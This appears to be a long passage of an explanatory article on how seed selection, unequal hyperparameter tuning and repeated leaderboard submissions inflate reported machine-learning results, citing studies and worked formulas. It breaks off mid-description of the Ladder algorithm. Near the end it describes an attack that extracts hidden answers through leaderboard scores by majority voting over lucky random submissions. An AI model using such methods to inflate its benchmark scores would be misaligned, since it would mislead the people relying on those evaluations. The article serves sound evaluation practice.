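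After 64 passes, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Some seeds exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and found that runs that did well on one half were hardly better than average on the other. Judging by the spread, the top quarter of runs on the first half must have been about a quarter of a point above average there, but they were only 0.02 points above average on the second half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

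The explanation is that fully trained models make nearly independent errors. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If success on one had no bearing on success on the other, both would be right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Each run is then like a series of separate coin tosses, one per image, with a different bias for each. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of images, the variance of the score is

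(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

The score varies between runs only because of images that some runs get right and others get wrong.

For the 64-pass models, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Jordan proves that the observed variance minus the predicted variance, after a tiny correction, is an unbiased estimate of the real variance g². Here that estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy, so real differences account for about one-twentieth of the observed variance.

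With these figures, the best of ten seeds would score 1.54 × 0.15 = 0.23 points above average on CIFAR-10, or 23 more correct answers. A twentieth of that is about 0.012 points, so on 10,000 new images the winning model would average about one more correct answer than a model with an arbitrary seed.

### Where some runs are better

Jordan's result holds for models that have finished training and face new data of the same kind. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 predicted for independent errors. Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so most of a lucky run's lead would have persisted on new data. Doubling the learning rate from its best value also made the estimated variance in true accuracy five times as large, although the standard deviation on the test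 set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

For fine-tuned language models, the benefit of picking the best seed depends on the model. Jordan fine-tuned both BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times on MRPC. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for test accuracy and 0.21 for true accuracy, so the fraction of a seed's advantage expected to carry over to new data is 0.21² / 0.80², or 7%. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, which gives 86%. Trying several seeds is therefore close to useless for BERT-base but worthwhile for BERT-large, the model that Dodge and colleagues used.

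Those fractions apply when the seed is chosen on MRPC's 1,725 test examples. Developers should choose it on the validation set, which has only 408. Noise variance is about four times as large on that set, which would lower the fraction for BERT-large to around 60%. Much of the benefit also comes from avoiding failed runs. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues suggesting that a more careful learning-rate schedule and longer training make such failures less common. With those changes, there would be less to gain from picking the best seed.

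The choice of seed also matters more when a model is used on a different kind of data from what it was trained on. In 1,000 ImageNet runs, true accuracy on ordinary photographs had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points, about the same as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same categories, it was 0.257 points. A developer could exploit that variation only by choosing runs by their accuracy on drawings, because the runs that score best on photographs do so mostly by chance.

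### Image generators and proofs of robustness

Recent work has found large real differences between seeds when the score is not accuracy. Image generators have no right answers to match, so researchers usually grade them by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one generator with different seeds and scored each copy on ten separate sets of images. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

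Retraining the generator changed its score 3.2 times as much (standard deviation 0.44) as producing a new set of images from the same generator (0.14). By the formula above, about nine-tenths of a lucky generator's lead would remain on a new set of images, compared with a twentieth for Jordan's classifiers. Error bars from repeatedly sampling one trained generator therefore measure only the smaller source of variation.

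Larger models and longer training did little to reduce the spread between seeds, which stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average FID across four model sizes and up to two million training steps. For the largest model, the best of about 20 seeds matched the worst seed's final score with half the training. A paper could present that difference as the result of a method that doubles training speed. Dufour and colleagues suggest treating any difference in FID below about 2% as inconclusive, though they tested only one family of generators on one dataset.

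A seed's lead can survive resampling and still depend on the settings. Most users of such generators turn on guidance, which steers each image more strongly towards the requested category. When the team tuned the strength of guidance for every generator, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4 and 8 of the 25 seeds moved by at least five places in the ranking. FID can also change because of differences that people cannot see, so the seed with the best FID does not necessarily produce images that look better to them.

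In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks with different random seeds to classify handwritten digits. For each network, they tried to prove for 100 test images that small changes to the image could not alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At one size of permitted change, however, the share of images with a successful proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The 11 papers they surveyed had reported improvements of 2 to 10 points in this share, all without confidence intervals.

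They repeated Jordan's test by splitting the 100 images in half. On the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 at every size of change, so a network that was robust on one half was almost certain to be robust on the other. On the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. These figures are rough because there were only ten networks. A measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8.

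Le and Cao conclude that picking the most robust seed is unsound, which is right if the aim is to show that a training method produces robust networks. But for the digits, their correlations suggest that an engineer who needs one robust network should train several, pick the most robust, and confirm its robustness on new images. They also used ordinary training, while many of the surveyed papers use training designed for robustness, whose results may vary less between seeds.

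### Telling noise from failed runs on language tasks

The same recipe can be stable on one language task and erratic on another. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Besides accuracy, they recorded how often two runs gave the same answer to a question. This makes it possible to estimate the noise. On a yes-or-no question, two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If d is the share of questions on which two runs disagree, the formula for independent errors becomes

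e² = d / (2n).

The table applies it to six of the tasks. If the observed standard deviation is close to the predicted one, there is no sign that some runs are better than others.

| Task | Questions | Disagreement between runs | Predicted from noise alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
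| MRPC | 408 | 7.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 277 | 7.2% | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 500 | 28.2% | 1.68 | 18.22 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, which may explain the low figure for GLUE's RTE. On QQP, QNLI and MRPC, noise alone accounts for the variation between seeds, so the best seed would probably do no better than the others on new questions.

On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, by contrast, the spread was more than ten times what noise would produce. The average accuracy was 69.6%, and three runs near 85% with two near chance would give both that average and that spread. The two versions of RTE are the same task and have about the same amount of training data, but Zhou and colleagues used twice the learning rate for the SuperGLUE version, which may be why some runs failed. They also tested the belief that 42 is a good seed and found that no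 seed was best across the tasks.

We can also use the formula to estimate roughly how much of Dodge and colleagues' 77.3% on RTE might be noise. Suppose BERT's successful runs all had a true accuracy of about 70% and any two disagreed on 15% to 30% of the 277 questions. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.3 points, and the best of 500 such runs would score 5 to 7 points above its true accuracy. On those assumptions, selection alone could produce most of the seven-point gain.

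For current language models, the variation between seeds is still often larger than the improvements under study. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning, so the best of five runs would score almost 6 points above average. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed affected the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or the recipe did. The seed barely affected other properties. With all three seeds, the model wrote its reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation separately for each score.

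### Significance tests on chosen seeds

A significance test does not protect against seed selection. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) showed this in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, using a method that adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes results vary more between seeds. They fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds at each of several privacy levels, and also without privacy protection.

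They then simulated a dishonest comparison. They drew ten of the 500 runs at random and labelled the best three the "proposed method". They drew another three at random as the "baseline". Both groups came from exactly the same recipe, so neither method was really better. They repeated this 1,000 times and applied two tests.

A paired t-test compares the two groups run by run. At the usual 5% level, it should find a difference about 50 times in 1,000 when there is none, but it found one 141 times without privacy protection and between 153 and 191 times with it. A common rule of thumb accepts a new method if its mean minus one standard deviation is higher than the baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. This rule did much worse, accepting the "proposed method" between 345 and 402 times even though it was identical to the baseline.

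The t-test fails because it calculates how often random runs would differ by as much as the observed gap, and the best three of ten are not random. On average they score 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, and they tend to lie close together, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Keeping the best 30 of 100 would make the problem worse, because the false advantage would be about as large but the test, with ten times as many runs, would nearly always detect it.

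In private training, choosing the seed can also compromise privacy. The privacy guarantee depends on an attacker not knowing what noise the training added. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that picking a seed by a rule the attacker could know or copy breaks this guarantee, so the seed has to be truly random.

### Fixing the seeds in advance

Researchers can guard against this by choosing the seeds before seeing any results, running all of them, and reporting the mean and spread over every run, including any that failed. Picard also recommends reporting the minimum and maximum, which would reveal two clusters of scores that the mean alone would not show. The baseline needs to be run and reported the same way. The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

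*MLToolBench* (2026) follows this protocol for AI agents that do machine-learning work. Its developers trained with seeds 42, 1337 and 2026, scored the final model from each run and did not use test results to choose between them. One of their methods succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of the tasks, which they report as a mean of 47.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the standard deviation reflects only variation from the reinforcement-learning stage. It could have been larger if they had also repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds.

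A developer who has to release a single model can still pick the best run, as long as they choose it using only validation data and report its score on the test set. Wang and colleagues did this for the GLUE baselines, each of which was the best of three runs. A developer who also makes a claim about the training recipe needs to report the mean score over all the runs.

Choosing a seed on validation data may bring only a small gain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models. The developers trained each type with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Its test loss was lower than that of the middle-ranked seed by an average of 0.008 and a median of only 0.003. The best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one. The developers suggest that more suitable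 validation data might close this gap, but some of it is bound to be noise, because picking the best of 100 test scores favors lucky ones.

Researchers can also select lucky runs without changing the seed. Picard notes that every small adjustment to a model is another random draw, even if it has no effect on average accuracy. Someone who makes 20 useless adjustments and keeps whichever scores best has in effect tried 20 seeds. Fixing the seed does not prevent this, because the same random numbers produce a different model once the training recipe changes. Rerunning the original and final versions with a new set of seeds will show whether the adjustment affected average accuracy.

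## Hyperparameter search and under-tuned baselines

Developers also search over hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually have no reason to expect one seed to work better than another, but a bad learning rate can make a good method perform badly, so they have to try several configurations and keep the one with the best validation score. This search can distort a comparison in two ways.

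The validation score of the best configuration in a hyperparameter search tends to be too high, as does the best score among several seeds. Scoring the chosen configuration on an untouched test set corrects this error.

A test set can't correct for unequal tuning effort. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies between configurations with a standard deviation of two points. If someone tries 100 configurations of one method and five of the other, then compares the best of each, the first will be about 2.7 points better on average, even with perfect measurements. The gap will show up on any test set because the winning model is more accurate. But it isn't evidence that the first method is better, since trying another 95 configurations of the second would probably have closed it.

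### Expected validation performance

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how the best score depends on the number of configurations tried. A developer who has already tried B random configurations can calculate this without any more training. Sort the validation scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B, and imagine picking n of them at random, with repeats allowed. The best of the n picks is no higher than vᵢ only if every pick comes from the lowest i scores, which has probability (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the corresponding probability for i − 1 leaves the chance that the best pick is exactly vᵢ. The expected best score is therefore

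Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all B scores.

If five configurations score 70, 71, 72, 74 and 78, the formula for n = 1 gives each score a weight of one-fifth and returns their mean, 73.0. For n = 3, the weights are 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 and 61/125, and the expected best score is 75.4. If a paper reported only the 78, readers with time to try one configuration would expect a score five points too high.

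Plotting the result for every n gives a curve of score against budget, and the curves of two methods can cross. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 configurations each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a task that grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten configurations, and the network did better with more. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, a difference of about eight of the 1,101 validation sentences. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in configurations or in time. A run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a run of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so ten configurations of the network take as long as about 250 of logistic regression.

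Another experiment compared ways of using ELMo, an early pre-trained language model, under different budgets of training time. With under two hours, simple word vectors worked better than ELMo. With between six hours and a day, the best choice was to use ELMo without changing its weights, as an earlier study had recommended. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better.

Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published results. The paper that introduced SciTail compared a new model with three others, including a simple word-overlap baseline. Dodge and colleagues expected the baseline to match its published accuracy after two random configurations, and the new model after 20. This suggests that the baseline had received less tuning, although the estimate depends on the ranges they searched. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a well-known reading-comprehension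 model, took 55 configurations and 18 days on a graphics card, but the BiDAF paper did not mention any such search.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimate is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1. The formula allows the same score to be picked more than once, and a repeat can never improve the maximum. Picking without repeats removes the bias. In the example above, there are ten ways to choose three of the five scores. The best of the three is 78 in six cases, 74 in three and 72 in one, for an average of 76.2 instead of 75.4. In a simulation with 25 configurations, the biased formula on average ranked a simple document classifier above a better one for budgets of 20 or more. Tang and colleagues also found that error bars from resampling the scores were unreliable. With 50 configurations and n = 20, the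 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased formula varies more from one set of configurations to the next. In their simulations, the original formula was closer to the true value on average. They also repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 random configurations of two real models, and the unbiased formula ranked the worse model higher more often. However, they set n equal to B in that test, where the unbiased formula returns the highest score. The result therefore also argues against the usual practice of comparing methods by their best scores. When B is much larger than n, the choice of formula hardly matters, so someone who wants to report the expected best of 20 configurations would do well to run 100.

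### Older methods after equal tuning

Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups tuned old and new methods to the same standard, and much of the reported progress disappeared. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs of recurrent network, then the standard type of language model: the LSTM, from 1997, and two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which a computer search had designed. An automatic tuner searched over the learning rate and about half a dozen other settings for each design, and needed around 1,500 trials for one typical model.

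The table shows results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

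The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the RHN's developers had already tuned their model well. The LSTM's lead over NAS is less certain than its lead over the RHN, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as NAS. Even a tie would undermine the claim that the newer design was better.

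Settings that work well on one dataset can work poorly on another. On Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. Earlier papers had reused their Penn Treebank settings for Wikitext-2.

Melis and colleagues also measured how lucky the winning runs were by retraining the best configurations with new seeds. The winning runs' validation perplexities were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. On Penn Treebank the reruns varied by roughly 0.4 points, which is small compared with the gaps in the table. If all 1,500 configurations had been equally good, the best would have been more than three standard deviations better than average. Most were evidently much worse than the winner, so luck could affect only which of the few near the top came first.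 The reruns used the same validation examples, so they don't measure luck with those examples.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They used the same architecture for every version and tried 100 random hyperparameter configurations of each on four datasets, then retrained the best configuration of each version on each dataset with 50 random seeds. Repeating the study would take nearly seven years on a single graphics card. The table gives average FID (lower is better) for four of the versions.

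| Version | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (non-saturating) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no version consistently beat the original, and that a supposedly worse version with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first may be too strong, because WGAN scored at least as well as the original on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on digits but almost 14 points on faces, several times the variation between seeds. However, WGAN's best settings for one dataset carried over to others less well than the original's did.

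Unequal tuning can persist for years if researchers copy a weak baseline from one paper to the next. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) report an example from metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images, such as photographs of the same bird species, close together. They found that many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Some of the low figures for that objective seem to have come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Later researchers kept citing those figures instead of running the old method themselves.

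The new methods often had other advantages. One widely cited paper used a stronger pre-trained network than its competitors. Before any further training, that network would have found the right bird species 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Most papers also had no validation set. Researchers chose settings, and often when to stop training, by looking at test accuracy, so selection bias as well as unequal effort distorted the scores.

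Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of hyperparameter search each. They searched using only the training half of the image categories, then trained each method with its best settings ten times and scored it on the other half. On birds, the contrastive loss found a matching image 59.7% of the time, and the best newer method 60.2%. On cars the figures were 69.8% and 74.7%, and on retail products 69.3% and 71.7%. The largest of these gains over 13 years is a relative improvement of 7%, far less than the doubling that papers had claimed.

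### Claims of faster training

Similar claims have appeared more recently about optimisers for pre-training language models. Most developers have long used AdamW, but many papers claim that their alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) started with a training recipe taken from GPT-3 that several of those papers had used for their AdamW baseline. They made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. Tuning the baseline can therefore speed up training as much as many papers had claimed for a new optimiser.

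They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. Starting from settings close to those in each optimiser's original paper, they varied one setting at a time, trained a model for every value on a grid, and adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, and found that only a few settings needed to change with scale, so they re-tuned only those for larger runs.

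To express the results as speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size,

L(D) = αD^(−b) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and α, b and β are constants. If another optimiser reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens, and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, a model trained with Muon did no better on downstream benchmarks than one trained with AdamW, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their original claim of a 1.4-times speedup was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

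Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair, because a setting that suits one can make another perform worse. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

Even a careful search finds settings that are best only for the set-up it was run on. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate before claiming a twofold speed-up, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. Wen and colleagues used properly shuffled data and found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

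Their own ranking also depends on the set-up. They report that a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two modified versions of AdamW, and suggest that the main reason is batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The other study did most of its tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while theirs had at least 400,000. They also trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters, so the claim that the advantage keeps shrinking in the largest models is an extrapolation. If a speed-up of 1.1 persisted, it would still save about 9% of the training tokens, a useful saving in an expensive run.

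### Small gains in reasoning models

For language models, test settings matter as well as training settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models that various groups had trained further to improve their mathematics. Many were trained with reinforcement learning from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters. The original papers had tested them with different software, numbers of attempts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is).

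Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all of them on the same software and hardware, with settings tuned for each method. Most scored well below their published results on AIME 2024. The table gives average scores in per cent over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Nobody retrained the models, so the seed affects only the words a model picks while answering.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
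|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

They point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 are within the range of scores the starting model produced in repeated runs. Anyone comparing single runs could therefore have seen a large gain, or none, by chance.

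But the range of single runs is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs. The starting model's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points (4.8 divided by the square root of 10). STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not just luck in sampling the answers. On AIME 2025, STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points, less than one standard error. Either its training or its developers' choices seem to have suited the 2024 questions in particular. DeepScaleR gained about eight points in both years, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept that its improvement is real.

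Fine-tuning on the written solutions of stronger models held up better than reinforcement learning. The model OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the ordinary assistant model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

The choice of baseline can also exaggerate a gain. On 500 problems from MATH, reinforcement learning raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% in a version called Oat-Zero. The gain looks large only against the base model, since the assistant version that Qwen's developers had released scored 82.9%.

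Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8. They recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and then keeping it fixed across benchmarks. A single temperature for all models would favour those it happened to suit. The tuning needs questions separate from the benchmark's, because if someone picked the best of ten temperatures on AIME's 30 questions, the top score would partly reflect luck.

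### Searching over prompts and software

Someone who can't retrain a model can still search for better instructions, worked examples or surrounding software. Programs such as DSPy automate this by generating many candidate prompts, scoring them on benchmark questions and refining the best. The highest score from such a search is inflated for the same reason as in hyperparameter search. A comparison is also unfair if a developer tries a hundred prompts on one model and only the default prompt on the other.

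*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called SIREN for reporting a score after this kind of search. The protocol requires a pool of questions that the search did not use.

1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts, so that nobody can add or change one later.
2. Split the pool of questions at random into two halves. Score every candidate on one half, and turn the scores into weights. If candidate k scores s_k, its weight is exp(s_k/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidate.
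3. Score every candidate on the other half, and average these scores using the weights from step 2. Luck on the first half can raise a candidate's weight but not its score on the second half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, a method that simulates how the result would vary with a different set of questions.

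For the bootstrap, the software first calculates the contribution ψᵢ of each question i to the final estimate. A question affects the estimate directly when it is in the half used for scoring, and indirectly when it is in the half that sets the weights. The software then draws a random number ζᵢ from a standard normal distribution for every question and calculates

(1/M) · Σ ζᵢ(ψᵢ − ψ̄),

where M is the number of questions and ψ̄ is the average contribution. Repeating this 2,000 times gives a distribution of simulated errors, and its width determines the confidence interval. None of this requires running the model or the search again.

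Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models, two ways of searching for prompts, four search budgets, and the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They compared the scores from each reporting method with a reference value calculated from very many random splits. Picking the prompt with the highest score on the whole pool and reporting that same score overstated the result by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

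This makes SIREN look better than it is, because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. The researchers set τ to 1 and measured scores as fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. If two candidates score 40% and 30%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. SIREN's figure therefore describes someone who picks a prompt almost at random from the shortlist, while most people would use the best one.

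For those people, a simpler method that Zhang and colleagues also tested is more relevant. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest scores on the whole pool, and that gap better measures how much reusing the questions inflates a score. The rest of the 1.0 to 3.1 points comes from the difference between the best prompt and a near-random one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the two effects.

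The distinction can affect whether a tuned prompt seems worth using. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt. After a DSPy search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, SIREN gave 19.3%, which suggests the search was useless. The simpler method gave 21.1%, so deploying the best prompt would probably have helped a little.

A smaller τ would bring SIREN's figure closer to what such a person gets, but its confidence intervals rely on weights that change smoothly with the scores. With a rule that always picks the winner, a single question can switch the choice between two nearly tied candidates. In simulations of such ties, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with that rule, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

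SIREN's intervals also apply only to the frozen shortlist. Another run of the same search might produce better or worse candidates, and only repeating the search would show how much that matters.

### Equal budgets and nested validation

The main protection against under-tuned baselines is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, using the same data and search procedure. Deciding what counts as equal tuning takes some judgement. Two methods given 50 configurations each use unequal amounts of compute if one takes 25 times as long to train. Dodge and colleagues also note that researchers may already know where to look for a popular method's best settings, which would make each of its 50 configurations more likely to be a good one. A method with many hyperparameters is harder to tune than one with few. Lucic and colleagues think it fair to let this difficulty count against the method,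 since users will face it too.

When equal tuning budgets are impossible, a comparison can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins. If a new method tuned over 20 configurations beats an LSTM tuned for 1,500 trials, more tuning of the new method would only strengthen the result, but if it loses, the reason could be the method or the budget.

A curve of expected score against budget lets readers compare methods at the budget they have. Readers also need to know the range searched for each setting, how many configurations the developer tried and how the developer chose them. Papers used to leave most of this out. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the ranges searched.

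One validation set and one test set are enough to correct the winner's inflated score if there is plenty of data. When data is scarce, nested validation makes better use of it. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. They run the whole search on the other four, using some of that data to train and the rest to validate, and score the winner on the part they set aside. They repeat this with each of the other parts and average the five scores. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search, rather than how well any one configuration works, because each round may choose a different winner.

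Nested validation with 50 configurations, four training runs per configuration and five rounds takes 1,000 runs for each method, plus one more per round to train the winning configuration. That is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. To reduce the amount of tuning, Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings for their smaller models and used it to predict the best settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They checked the prediction once, with a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. A researcher who tunes a new method this way can do the same for the baseline.

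## Testing many versions against one leaderboard

When developers test many versions of a model and pick the best, its score is inflated, but scoring it again on an untouched test set can correct this. On a public leaderboard, the test set rarely stays untouched, because developers see how each version scores and use that to decide what to try next. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive overfitting. The model's score rises above its true accuracy, even if the developers never saw the questions.

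### How scores reveal hidden answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only the scores a leaderboard returns. Suppose a competition has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and someone submits 200 lists of random answers. The scores will average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so about half of the lists will score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on every question. Each list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list would score about 55% on these questions and 50% on any others, since the attacker has no model and has not read the questions.

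Submitting the best of the 200 random lists would score about 52.2%. The attack scores higher because it uses information from all the good lists. Its advantage grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 61% and the best single list would score about 52.6%.

Honest developers can do a milder version of this by accident. If they keep every change that raises the leaderboard score and build the next version on top of it, they collect changes that happen to suit the test questions. Standard statistics offers no guarantee here. For k models that someone fixed before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one score is more than ε away from the model's true accuracy is at most

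2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 3,000 questions, the size of RTE's test set, this formula gives a 95% probability that every error is below 3.7 points for 100 models and below 4.6 points for 10,000. Trying more models therefore does little harm as long as earlier scores don't influence later models. If they do, the formula no longer applies.

### Submission limits and private scores

GLUE's limit of two submissions a day slows adaptive overfitting, but one account can still make 730 submissions a year. Entrants also get back the same score that determines their ranking.

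Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, also limits how often people can resubmit. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001. This hides almost nothing, since one answer out of 4,000 changes the score by 0.00025.

Kaggle's stronger protection is to split the test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers to all the questions without knowing which part each question is in. During the competition they see only their public scores, but the private scores decide who wins. In the attack above, the combined list would rise on the public leaderboard but score no better than guessing on the private one.

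A private test set gives this protection only until the organisers publish its scores. If they reused it in a second competition, participants could fit their models to it. It also does not protect the public leaderboard, which can be misleading for as long as the competition runs.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to keep the public leaderboard accurate by giving participants less feedback. It uses error rates, so lower scores are better.

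1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. When a participant submits answers, the organiser calculates their error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If the error rate is lower than the participant's displayed best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser displays the old best again and reveals nothing else.

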